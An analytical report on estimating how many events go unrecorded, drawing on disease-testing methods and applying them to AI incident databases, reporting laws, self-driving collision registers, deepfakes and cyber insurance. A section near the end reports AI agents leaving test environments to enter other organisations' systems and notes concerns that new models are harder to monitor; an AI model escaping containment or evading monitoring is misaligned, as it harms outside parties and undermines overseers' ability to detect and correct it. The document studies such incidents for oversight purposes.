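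Benatia and colleagues combined daily figures from all US states between 31 March and 7 April 2020, and compared each state with itself on the previous day. The infected share of a population hardly changes overnight, so a change in positivity should mostly reflect a change in who took the test. They fitted the curve to these daily changes, then extended it to each state's whole population.

The extension is valid only if changes in the number of tests are unrelated to changes in infection. If a state tests more because infections are surging, positivity falls less than it otherwise would, selection looks weaker than it is, and the estimate comes out too high. Benatia and colleagues checked this by allowing each state its own growth trend and got nearly the same results. States must also ration tests in similar ways, which is plausible for that week because they all had the same federal guidelines.

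The hardest condition to check is that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data. Even New York, which had tested the most, had run only about 24 tests per 1,000 residents by 12 April, so the estimate relies on the formula alone for how positivity would fall among nearly everyone else. Benatia and colleagues write that their intervals would be wider if they accounted for uncertainty about the model.

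Late reporting can also look like selective testing. North Carolina's recorded positivity was 98.6 percent on 7 April, and Mississippi's was 0.8 percent a day earlier. The most likely explanation is that laboratories or states published positive and negative results at different times. A state that publishes negatives in batches will have high positivity on days with few recorded tests and low positivity on days with many, even if its doctors choose whom to test at random.

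Nationally, Benatia and colleagues estimated 12 infections for every identified case. The ratio ranged from 8.7 in New York to 19.4 in Oklahoma, which had done only about 6 tests per 1,000 people. Michigan and Rhode Island had similar numbers of reported cases per resident, but Michigan had roughly twice as many estimated infections.

These results agreed fairly well with outside evidence. Across 14 places with antibody surveys, the median difference between the survey estimates and these was 23 percent. A method that works backwards from deaths gave a median state infection rate of 0.75 percent, compared with 1.0 percent here. The similarity to Wu and colleagues' nine infections per case is weaker support, because both teams used the COVID Tracking Project's data. The two teams' infection totals also differ more than their ratios do. Benatia and colleagues' state figures add up to about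 6.5 million infections in the first week of April, while Wu and colleagues' estimate reached that total only on 18 April.

### Other illnesses and positivity

Positivity can also change because of diseases that the test does not detect. *Biases in Routine Influenza Surveillance Indicators Used to Monitor Infection Incidence* (Eales, McCaw and Shearer, 2024) shows this for flu. If 100 people with flu and 300 with other infections visit clinics in a week and all take a flu test, positivity is 25 percent. If the other infections then fall to 100, positivity doubles to 50 percent, although flu has not changed. In the United States, flu positivity peaked higher in 2012–13 than in 2019–20, but the other measures of flu were more than twice as high in 2019–20.

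Eales and colleagues recommend multiplying positivity by the rate at which people visit clinics with flu-like symptoms. In the example, 400 visits at 25 percent positivity and 200 visits at 50 percent both give 100 flu patients. This method removes the effect of other illnesses and of changes in the number of tests. It works if clinics test a random sample of these patients, such as every tenth one, in addition to the tests that doctors order for treatment. The result still leaves out infected people who stayed at home.

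### The detected share and care-seeking

To include people who stayed at home, researchers have to measure how many sick people see a doctor. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, did this for swine flu by following a case through every step on its way to the official count. The steps resemble the funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe for AI incidents, but most of the shares came from surveys, outbreak investigations or earlier studies. For patients who did not need hospital treatment, the ranges were:

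| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| A sick person seeks medical care | 42–58% |
| The clinic takes a specimen | 19–34% |
| The clinic sends it for confirmation | 20–30% until 12 May, then 5–15% |
| The test detects the virus | 90–100% |
| The result reaches the national count | 95–100% (assumed) |

Multiplying the midpoints gives a reported share of about 3 percent until 12 May and about 1.2 percent afterwards. In their simulations, Reed and colleagues estimated 33 illnesses per reported case before that date and 84 after it. The ratio rose because new guidance told clinics to concentrate confirmatory testing on hospital patients. Even if the epidemic had not changed, the guidance would have cut reported cases outside hospitals by about 60 percent. Overall, they estimated that 43,677 reported cases represented 3.0 million illnesses, with a range of 1.8 to 5.7 million. Among hospital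 patients, each reported case represented only 2.7 illnesses.

A testing rule can affect some groups more than others. When authorities restricted testing again in November 2009, recorded cases among schoolchildren fell abruptly (He, 2026). Someone who didn't know about the restriction could have concluded from the records that the virus had moved on to adults.

The first step in the chain depends on whether sick people see a doctor. *Using a community based survey of healthcare seeking behavior* found that 67.9 percent of Beijing adults with flu-like illness saw a doctor during the 2013–14 epidemic, compared with 52.3 percent outside it. England's official estimates for the 2009 epidemic did not account for how news coverage and public anxiety affected visits to doctors, so Brooks-Pollock, Tilston and colleagues (2011), in *Using an online survey of healthcare-seeking behaviour*, measured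 care-seeking with a survey that ran throughout the epidemic.

The reported share can also differ greatly between years. *Quantifying the annual incidence and underestimation of seasonal influenza* estimates that 2.6 percent of flu illnesses in Canada were reported in 2011–12 and 1.2 percent a year later. Confirmed infections rose 2.6-fold, from 10,271 to 26,671, while estimated illnesses rose almost sixfold, from 390,000 to 2.3 million.

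A model can fit past cases well even if it ignores such changes. *The tale of two assumptions* (2025) compares two models of flu in Alberta, Canada, one with a constant detection rate and one with a rate that changed during the season. Both fitted the complete seasons accurately, but they implied different numbers of infections per detected case. The model with the changing rate predicted the timing of the peak four weeks in advance.

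*Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts* (Moss, Zarebski and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar correction on Australia's severe 2017 flu season. It used data from Flutracking, a weekly online survey that asks volunteers about symptoms, visits to doctors and flu tests. People with symptoms became much more likely to see a doctor and have a test that year. Adjusting for this improved forecasts in Brisbane, Melbourne and Sydney, but made them worse in Perth, where the records came from a public laboratory and 40 to 60 percent of the cases were hospital patients. The correction was measured on the general public, so it did not suit these more severe cases, who seek care regardless of news coverage.

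These multipliers don't require a disease to be contagious. *Estimated Burden of Coccidioidomycosis* applies the method to valley fever, which people catch from a fungus in soil, but the literature had no value for three of the multipliers, including the share of patients who seek care. Available values can also be out of date. *Estimated incidence of influenza in Guangzhou, China, 2019–2022* uses consultation rates from a 2008 survey, although the pandemic may well have changed how readily people visited a doctor.

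### Infections detected at home

A person can also detect an infection without anyone recording it. From early 2022 the US government distributed large numbers of rapid home tests but had no central system for collecting the results. *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests* (Santillana, Uslu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many positive results never reached the official count. It used an online survey that ran about every six weeks from June 2020 to January 2023 and collected 408,515 responses from 306,799 adults. The survey asked whether people had ever tested positive and, if so, in which month they had been ill.

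Up to January 2022 the survey and the official counts agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.96 and similar levels. From February 2022 the correlation fell to 0.55. Wastewater data helped show which of the two had gone wrong, because the amount of virus in wastewater does not depend on whether people test or report. Its correlation with the survey stayed high, at 0.92 before the change and 0.89 after it, while its correlation with the official counts fell from 0.79 to 0.31.

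Santillana and colleagues estimated that tests confirmed about 79 million infections between February 2022 and January 2023, with an interval of 71 to 86 million. Official records contained 25 million, so about two-thirds of test-confirmed infections were missing from them. The estimate excludes infections that nobody tested for.

The size of the gap is less certain than the interval implies, because respondents came from commercial online panels instead of a random sample. Another online survey found that the records missed 2.6 million home-detected infections over two months in spring 2022, while Santillana and colleagues' figures imply about 6 million over the same period.

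Santillana and colleagues found this loss by asking people directly. Positivity rates at clinics could not have revealed it, because clinics have no record of tests taken at home.

### What these methods require

The requirements apply to any record of events, whether the events are infections, crimes or AI incidents:

1. There is a defined unit to examine, such as a person, a decision or a conversation, and someone knows how many units exist.
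2. The record includes every examination, along with those that found nothing, and dates positive and negative results in the same way.
3. The rule for choosing what to examine is known. It stays the same across the times and places under comparison, or the record notes when and where it changed.
4. Someone has measured how often an examination misses a real event and how often it raises a false alarm. For rare events the false-alarm rate must be very low. In the example of 1 million people, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent would produce about 20,000 false positives, more than all the positives in the calculation.
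5. There is direct evidence about unexamined units, ideally from a small random sample. Failing that, the number of examinations must vary widely for reasons unrelated to the number of events.
6. Each step between an event and the record has a measured pass rate, from the same period and the same kind of event.
7. A separate source covers events that someone detected but did not report.

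## How AI incidents come to be reported

News-based incident databases meet almost none of these requirements, because an AI incident enters them only if someone notices harm, blames an AI system for it and makes it public. In clinical testing, by contrast, someone chooses a person to test, and the laboratory records the result even if it is negative.

### Searches that find nothing

People don't file reports when an AI system works properly. The AI Incident Database contains what its contributors submit, not a list of everything they read, so its users cannot tell whether a rise in reports means that contributors read more or that they found incidents at a higher rate. Suppose the database gains 10 incidents involving medical chatbots in March and 20 in April. If contributors read 1,000 articles about such chatbots in March and 2,000 in April, they found incidents at the same rate in both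 months. If they read 1,000 each month, the rate doubled.

The database's closest equivalent to negative test results is submissions that do not become new incidents. In spring 2026 the database held about one incident for every four submissions, but this ratio is not a positivity rate, because contributors submit articles they already think describe an incident and many submissions concern incidents already on file.

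The OECD's monitor does have a count of searches, which is the number of articles its news service processes. Each search covers an article rather than a use of AI, so the count measures how thoroughly the monitor searches the news, not how thoroughly anyone searches for harm. If hiring software wrongly rejects an applicant and no journalist writes about it, none of those articles will mention the case.

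A count of zero is hard to interpret without negative results. If a clinic runs 5,000 tests and finds no infections, the infection is probably rare among its patients. The AI Incident Database recorded no self-driving incidents in 73 of the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025. Abraham and colleagues label these months "no evidenced occurrence" and warn that the label reflects limits in detection and reporting and does not guarantee that no harm occurred. California's mandatory collision reports show that the warning is justified.

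### What makes an incident newsworthy

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the incidents most likely to reach a database are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by AI. Inclusion is also more likely if the victim speaks English and has money or a public voice. A typical example is an American chatbot whose shocking answer spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. Discrimination cases that reach court have a moderate chance of inclusion, as do terrorism-related incidents that authorities keep quiet for national security reasons. Slow, diffuse harm to poor or remote people has the lowest chance.

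An incident can be at a disadvantage at every step, and these disadvantages multiply. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. If a credit-scoring harm were half as likely as a chatbot harm to pass each step, it would be 1/64 as likely to reach the database. Equal numbers of reports would then mean 64 times as many credit-scoring harms as chatbot harms. The share of incidents reported for one kind of harm is therefore of little use for estimating the share for another.

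Records of deliberate harm have a further gap because attackers do not disclose how often they use AI, and failed attacks usually go unreported. A database might contain the one voice-cloning fraud that succeeded and none of the 50 that failed.

Testing also favours severe cases, as news reporting does. In early 2020, American clinics tested mostly people with moderate to severe symptoms, and in the 2009 flu epidemic the official count included a much larger share of hospital patients than of milder cases. But researchers can look up the guidance that told doctors whom to test, while editors have no comparable written rule for what is newsworthy. Repetition also makes a story less newsworthy, so a fraud identical to many earlier ones may not get an article, whereas a patient with a high fever still qualifies for a test regardless of how many came before.

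Databases can also influence the news they rely on. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* reported that a study had found such fraud on an industrial scale. Such coverage could lead more victims to suspect a deepfake and more journalists to look for similar cases, which would increase reports even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

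The database's criteria for inclusion also change. Its founder, McGregor (2026), writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that after eight years the database still constantly refines its process for deciding what to accept. Each change can raise or lower the share of incidents that are reported, much as a new testing rule can change the share of infections that are detected.

### Late, repeated and mistaken reports

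Self-driving incidents had an average reporting delay of 170 days in Abraham and colleagues' data. For deepfake incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day. The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest, because a few very late reports can greatly increase an average but hardly affect a median. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the self-driving delays implies a median of about 17 days. (The fit is rough, since the same curve implies an average of about 490 days.)

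By that curve, about 40 percent of self-driving reports arrive more than a month after the event, and 12 percent more than a year after. For the latest month, the database would therefore contain most of the deepfake incidents that will ever be reported but lack many of the self-driving ones. Someone who compared the two could wrongly conclude that deepfakes made up a growing share of AI incidents.

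Delays are known only for incidents that have already become public. The one-day median delay does not yet include, for example, a deepfake fraud from 2025 that first becomes public in a 2028 lawsuit, so the true median is probably longer. Laboratory results are also delayed, but the delay is limited because a clinic has to find the virus before the patient recovers.

One event can also produce many reports. The 75 self-driving incidents had 565 reports, or 7.5 each, while the 296 deepfake incidents had 1,114, or 3.8 each. Deepfakes therefore outnumber self-driving cars by four to one in incidents but only two to one in reports. Conversely, a single entry can cover many events. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of harmful conversations behind 12 entries about chatbots and self-harm in 2025. The estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from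 two entries about general patterns.

Some reports wrongly blame AI. For example, a woman who gets a call from someone pretending to be her grandson may believe that criminals cloned his voice with AI, when the caller was only imitating him. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms, so it can include such cases. A laboratory can measure its false-positive rate by testing samples known to contain no virus, but the database's editors have no comparable set of events in which they know AI played no part.

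Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded incidents as a hard lower bound on the true number. This is reasonable for broad categories, where missing incidents probably far outnumber mistaken ones, but less safe for narrow questions. For example, the database had only two cases involving chatbots and self-harm for 2024, so if one allegation had been mistaken, only one real case would have been on record.

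### Why companies and governments hold back

A company that documents harm from its product may create evidence for a lawsuit, whereas a patient who tests positive may lose a few days' wages. McGregor explains the problem through tort law, under which people seek compensation for injuries. Claimants must show that they were harmed, and a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. AI companies face similar claims, including product liability suits against OpenAI. McGregor concludes that the companies best able to understand AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them.

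The argument explains why companies might stay silent, but McGregor gives no figures for how much they leave out. The history of the AI Incident Database is consistent with the argument. McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own collections, but says this has not happened as hoped. Wei and Heim note that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society. Fear of lawsuits may not be the only reason for companies' silence, since not reporting also saves them time and money.

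McGregor notes, however, that many companies collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and records of flaws in their models, without describing them as harm. Some of the missing information is therefore recorded, but not as incidents.

A complaint log has an advantage over a news database because the company also knows how much people used the product. If users had 10 million conversations with a chatbot and made 3,000 complaints, the complaint rate was 3 per 10,000 conversations. But the log omits users who did not notice the harm or did not bother to complain, and some complaints may be about problems other than harm, such as slow replies. Wei and Heim found that some model developers had no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms did not always ask what had happened.

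McGregor also tells company lawyers that incident reporting is the best way to show that AI products are getting safer. But a fall in reports can show this only if the company also publishes how much people use its products and keeps the same reporting channel. Moving the complaint form to a page that few users visit, for example, would reduce complaints without making the products safer.

Political resistance is one reason governments don't collect reports of AI harms, which could increase the legal liability of powerful companies. Sharing data on security vulnerabilities meets less resistance, because governments have long done it and most people consider it useful to companies and the public. McGregor therefore recommends that governments start with security incidents and broaden their scope later. This may be the most practical way to begin, but a register of security incidents would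 omit other harms, such as faulty hiring software rejecting applicants.

Wei and Heim say that regulators may even prefer not to know about incidents that reflect badly on their own work, and that fines deter voluntary reports. American aviation avoids part of this problem because NASA runs a confidential reporting system. NASA does not regulate airlines, so pilots and other staff have less to fear from it than from the regulator. Such a system should increase the share of incidents reported, but it still receives no reports of uneventful flights.

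### Reporting duties in December 2026

Some companies now have a legal duty to report AI incidents. The main laws in Europe and the United States are:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies responsible for high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Formally in force, but most rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply |
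| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Starts in January 2027 |

Under Article 55, developers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The chapter containing this duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the law's timetable. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, according to the National Law Review. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes how the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information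 on 24 August.

The position under Article 73 is less clear. The article requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The July amendments postponed most of Chapter III, including the rules that define a high-risk system, but not Article 73 itself. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

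White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as limited to Chapter III. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists Article 73 as applying to high-risk systems in regulated products since 2 August 2026. A company could still argue that it has no high-risk systems until the definition applies. The maker of the faulty hiring software, for example, may not have to report anything under Article 73 before December 2027.

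The amendments also change where some reports go. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Providers of high-risk systems in these groups must report to the AI Office, which then informs the national authority. The regulation gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their products after sale. Until then, providers may differ widely in how hard they look for incidents.

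California's law requires companies to report incidents to the state government and creates a hotline for the public, according to Wei and Heim. They also say China and South Korea have reporting duties for general-purpose AI, whereas Mengesha and colleagues found no AI-specific duties outside the EU, California and New York as of May 2026. The two papers may use different definitions, since the Chinese rule that Wei and Heim cite requires companies to report illegal content even if it caused no incident.

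Outsiders will probably learn little from these reports. Mengesha and colleagues say that the EU has no mandate to combine the reports or share them publicly, and that California and New York do not require public disclosure either. Even regulators may lack a complete count of incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU.

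### How a new duty changes the reported share

Suppose AI causes 1,000 serious incidents a year, and journalists find 2 percent of them, so a public database gains 20 reports. A new law then requires companies to report 300 of these incidents. Companies report 60 percent, or 180, and the authority publishes the reports. Journalists still find 2 percent of the other 700, or 14. The database now gains 194 reports a year, nearly ten times as many, although the number of incidents has not changed.

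If the authority keeps the reports confidential, the public database still gains about 20 entries a year. The reported share is then much higher for the regulator than for the public database. A researcher who applied the regulator's share to the public database would greatly underestimate the number of hidden incidents.

Disease surveillance has had similar breaks, such as the new guidance on flu testing in 2009 and the spread of home tests in 2022. Abraham and colleagues list variable testing among the distortions that public health agencies have long had to handle. Testing is no more stable than reporting, but the number of tests often shows when testing changed and by how much. The start date of a duty to report AI incidents is also public, but the share of companies that comply is not.

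A sudden change in reporting can also help to estimate the share of incidents reported before it. In the example, journalists had found 6 of the 300 incidents covered by the law, and companies then reported 180, which is 30 times as many. Since the new share cannot exceed 100 percent, the old share was at most 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent. The true share was 2 percent. Dyck and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the increased scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients after the firm collapsed.

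This method needs public reports, the same definition of an incident before and after the change, a stable rate of harm, and enough incidents. The California and New York laws cover only very severe events at a few companies, and an increase from zero reports to two would be far too small to use. Companies might also change their behaviour when the law starts, for instance by classifying borderline events as too minor to report.

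### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, consider a July incident at OpenAI reportable under the AI Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. The July incident happened during an internal security evaluation, and OpenAI disclosed it both publicly and to the AI Office. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in October the AI Office was looking into incidents at both companies, while lawyers disputed how far the law reached.

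These disclosures show how much the record can depend on the company that caused the event. An organisation whose systems an agent enters may notice an intruder, but it would probably need the developer's logs to learn that the intruder was an AI agent from a test. If an agent leaves its test environment without entering anyone else's system, the developer may be the only party able to detect it. In that case, the same company runs the system, looks for the failure, decides whether it counts as an incident and bears the consequences of reporting it. In disease testing, a patient, a doctor and a laboratory usually split these roles, and the laboratory has no reason to hide a positive result.

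A company that monitors its agents closely will also find more of their incidents. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. The first reviews every test and discloses all 20, while the second reviews a tenth of its tests and discloses two. The first looks ten times as dangerous because it searched more thoroughly. Detection may also get worse over time. According to Uuk, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, disclosures could fall while incidents increase.

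Developers could make their disclosures more informative by publishing how many tests they reviewed, how they chose them and how many reviews found nothing. If the second company disclosed two incidents among 1,000 tests chosen randomly from 10,000, a regulator could estimate a total of about 20, not counting any the reviewers missed.

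## Checking incident databases against fuller registers and against each other

If a law requires companies to report every event of a certain kind, researchers can count how many also reached a news-based database. This measures the reported share directly, without a model of how incidents spread. Few kinds of AI incident have such a mandatory register, but self-driving car collisions in California do. Abraham and colleagues used that register to test how closely the AI Incident Database follows what happens on the road.

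### Self-driving cars in California

Companies that test self-driving cars in California have ten days to report any collision that damages property or injures or kills someone, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2026). They must also report how many miles their cars drive.

Abraham and colleagues took the 75 self-driving incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025 and applied a procedure modelled on disease surveillance:

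1. Count incidents by the month in which they happened, with a zero for months that had none.
2. Increase the counts for the last six months to allow for late reports.
3. Divide by miles driven where the mileage is known (December 2020 to November 2024).
4. Express each month's figure as a distance from the average, in standard deviations, and calculate the trend over three months.
5. Assign each month to one of six phases by fixed rules. A month without incidents is "no evidenced occurrence", for example, and a month with a clearly rising trend is usually "rapid expansion".

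They then applied the same rules to the collision register. The two records had little in common:

| | AI Incident Database | California's register |
|---|---|---|
| Events per month | 0–4 | 0–22 |
| Months labelled "no evidenced occurrence" | 54% | None |
| Sudden changes in the level | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

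The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing the database to lag by two months raised it to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, against the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

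Abraham and colleagues describe the comparison as covering 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has only 74. Eighty-five months would end in January 2026. Their total of 793 collision reports also fits the longer period, because California's list has about 670 collisions up to February 2025 and about 790 up to the end of that year. If they treated the last 11 months as months without incidents in the database, some of the disagreement results from that error. They also write that every month had at least one collision, but the state's list has none for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023.

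Small numbers explain much of the remaining disagreement. Suppose the database recorded a constant 8 percent of collisions, chosen at random. From January 2019 to February 2025 the register averaged 9.1 collisions a month, with a variance of 22.7. The database would then gain fewer than one incident a month, and about half of all months would have none. If m is the average, v the variance and p the reported share, the expected correlation r between the two records is given by:

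**r² = pv / (pv + (1 − p)m)**

With these figures r is 0.42, so even a perfectly stable reported share would produce only a moderate correlation. The observed 0.123 is much lower, but the database also includes incidents outside California, which cannot match anything in the register. If those made up half of its incidents and occurred independently, the expected correlation would fall to 0.22. With so few months of data, chance could explain the difference between 0.22 and 0.123.

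The phase comparison has a similar weakness. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and those months could not match because no month in the register had that label. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 matches expected by chance.

The comparison therefore shows that monthly counts in the database are a very poor guide to collisions, but it does not prove that the reported share changed. The best evidence of a change comes from Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. Cruise's collisions in the register fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, the level of self-driving incidents rose by 0.37 standard deviations over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in media coverage. The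 rise was not statistically significant, but the level should have fallen if the database tracked collisions.

### What share of collisions reached the database

Abraham and colleagues do not calculate the reported share, but a rough figure follows from their incident counts and the dates in California DMV's list:

| Period | Incidents in the database | Collisions in the register | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
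| December 2020 to November 2024 | 39 | About 491 | 8% |
| Rest of July 2014 to February 2025 | 36 | About 307 | 12% |
| Whole period | 75 | About 798 | 9% |

If the ratio had been constant, about 46 of the 75 incidents would have fallen in the four years from December 2020. The actual number was 39, and chance could explain the difference. Ratios for single years would be even less certain, because each would depend on about ten incidents and could easily be off by a third.

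The ratio of 8 percent probably overstates the share of these collisions that reached the database, because some of the 39 incidents happened outside California and others were not collisions. One of the non-collisions concerns allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

The supposedly complete register also has gaps. It covers cars in testing but not those in commercial service. *CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–24 session, proposed extending the reporting duty to cars in commercial use. The register lists Cruise collisions dated 6 and 27 October 2023 but none dated 2 October, the day the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian, so one of the best-known incidents in the database appears to be missing from the register.

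Some entries in a mandatory register may also not belong there. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes how the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined crash reports that companies had sent to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. The institute's researchers removed about a quarter of the reported crashes, including hundreds of redundant records and cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. If the same were true of California's register, about 368 of the 491 collisions would remain and the ratio would rise from 8 to 11 percent.

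The definition of a relevant collision can make an even bigger difference. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) started with 615 California reports from April 2018 to January 2024 and kept only the 322 that involved crashes between two vehicles with the self-driving car in autonomous mode.

A rate based on news reports can be very misleading. The cars drove 23.4 million miles in the four years, so the database had 1.67 incidents per million miles. Abraham and colleagues call this comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but warn that the two figures count different events. The register had 21 collisions per million miles, more than 12 times the database's figure. Companies must report minor bumps that would never reach the police, so the register's figure does not mean that the cars were ten times as dangerous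 as human drivers. But how close the database's rate comes to the human rate depends on how many collisions the database missed.

### Why one multiplier is not enough

Multiplying the database's incidents by 12.6, the number of collisions in the register for each incident in the database, gives poor estimates for individual months. It reproduces the four-year total because the multiplier was calculated from that total. But for a month without incidents in the database, the estimate is zero, although the register averaged about ten collisions a month. For a month with four incidents, the estimate is 50, more than twice the highest monthly number in the register.

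Combining many months reduces these random errors, but it does not help if the reported share changes. Suppose collisions double from 1,000 one year to 2,000 the next, while the reported share falls from 8 to 4 percent because journalists lose interest in minor crashes. The database gains 80 incidents in both years, so a multiplier of 12.5 gives 1,000 collisions each time, which is half the true number in the second year. To correct the multiplier, the analyst would have to consult the register again, and could then count collisions without the database.

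### Can experts recover what the statistics miss?

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts who read the incident reports can identify changes that their statistical methods miss. They demonstrate this using only the database. They exclude incidents outside California and those involving Teslas, which human drivers were supposed to be supervising. They then assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that the number of incidents depends mainly on how far the cars drive.

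This approach led them to three events: Waymo's first California incident in February 2016, an injury crash in June 2022 that revealed Cruise's growing presence, and the October 2023 crash that led to Cruise's withdrawal. They say that two of these match the most important changes in the register, which surround its period of highest risk. The closest matches are the changes in December 2021, six months before the June 2022 crash, and August 2023, two months before the October 2023 crash.

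Reading the reports probably helps, because a person can recognise from one article that a company has started a large new service, while in a monthly count that article is just one more report. But Abraham and colleagues already knew the history of Waymo and Cruise and had the register's results for comparison, so the test was not blind. The match could also easily have occurred by chance, since the register has five sudden changes between January 2019 and February 2025, and about three-quarters of the months are within six months of one of them.

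A better test would give reports about an unfamiliar product to experts who had not seen the register. They would write down the dates of any changes, and how confident they were, before anyone compared their answers with the full record. Even success would show only that experts can tell when incidents become more or less common. Knowing that Cruise expanded in 2022, for example, is not enough to work out how many collisions went unreported.

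### Deepfakes, where no register exists

For deepfakes there is no register to check against. Abraham and colleagues applied a similar procedure to 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, using their GitHub measure of available tools in place of miles driven and Google searches as a measure of public attention. They predicted the number of incidents in each month as follows:

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × searches + log(tools)

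Here t is time, and the other letters are values the model estimates from the data. If a month has more incidents than the model predicts, Abraham and colleagues treat the difference as excess risk. They found that excess risk rose suddenly in March 2022 and then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the mean for 43 months. They concluded that the risk from deepfakes had moved to a lasting, higher level.

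The rise in excess risk in March 2022 persisted under different settings, such as how quickly old tools lose importance. This makes it less likely that one arbitrary choice produced the result, but every version used the same incident reports. If editors had started recording twice as large a share of deepfakes that month, excess risk would have risen without any change in harm. The adjustment for searches would correct for this only if searches had changed too. The effect of searches was also uncertain. An increase of one standard deviation in searches was associated with 88 percent more incidents, but the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.121).

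The claim that risk stayed high also depends on how many sudden changes the method allows. With two, the last 43 months form a single period of high risk. With four, excess risk first becomes high in January 2023, at 0.69 standard deviations above the mean, then falls to 0.05 for February to September 2025. Those last eight months would count as "dormant" by Abraham and colleagues' threshold of 0.14. Yet the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month in that period, more than in any earlier one. Excess risk was low because the measure of available tools had grown so much that the model predicted about that many incidents.

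Recorded deepfake incidents rose from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2 a month in 2025. If the true number had stayed constant, the reported share would have had to rise 66-fold, which is possible only if it started at 1.5 percent or less. A real increase is more likely, because deepfakes have become much easier to make. But the data don't show how much of the rise came from better reporting, or whether there are ten or 10,000 unreported deepfakes for each recorded one.

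### Insurance claims as a fuller list of cyberattacks

An insurer's records can serve as a fuller list where no law requires public reporting. A company that hides a cyberattack from its customers may still tell its insurer to claim compensation. In 2022, researchers working with Verisk Extreme Events Solutions, a firm that models insurance losses, used such records to estimate how many attacks on American companies become public.

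They had claims from more than 30,000 cyber insurance policies and a collection of more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents, gathered over decades from news websites, company filings and other sources. For each company size, they divided the frequency of claims by the frequency of public incidents. For example, if companies with a certain revenue made 2 claims per 100 policies a year, and public sources had 1 incident per 100 such companies a year, the correction factor would be 2.

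The factor exceeded 100 for the smallest companies and was close to 1 for the largest. Small companies far outnumber large ones, so only about 3 percent of all incidents were public. The type of attack also mattered, but much less than company size. The factor for social engineering, in which an attacker deceives an employee, was more than double that for hacking, and ransomware had the highest factor of the three. The researchers suggest this is because companies had to disclose stolen data but not ransom demands. Among industries, wholesale trade had the most under-reporting and retail the least.

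Such differences matter even if the reported share for each group never changes. Suppose a database has 50 incidents at large companies, where every incident becomes public, and 50 at small companies, where 1 in 100 does. The true total is 50 + 5,000 = 5,050, or 50.5 times the number of reports. If the database has 150 reports the next year, the same multiplier gives about 7,600 incidents. But if all 50 additional reports concern large companies, the true total is 5,100, and if they all concern small companies, it is 10,050.

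The figure of 3 percent is uncertain. Companies that buy cyber insurance may suffer more or fewer attacks than others. The researchers acknowledge that their list has too many very small companies compared with census data, which could exaggerate under-reporting in that group. For larger retailers, the factor falls below 1, which would mean that more attacks became public than took place. Neither claims nor news reports include attacks that nobody noticed.

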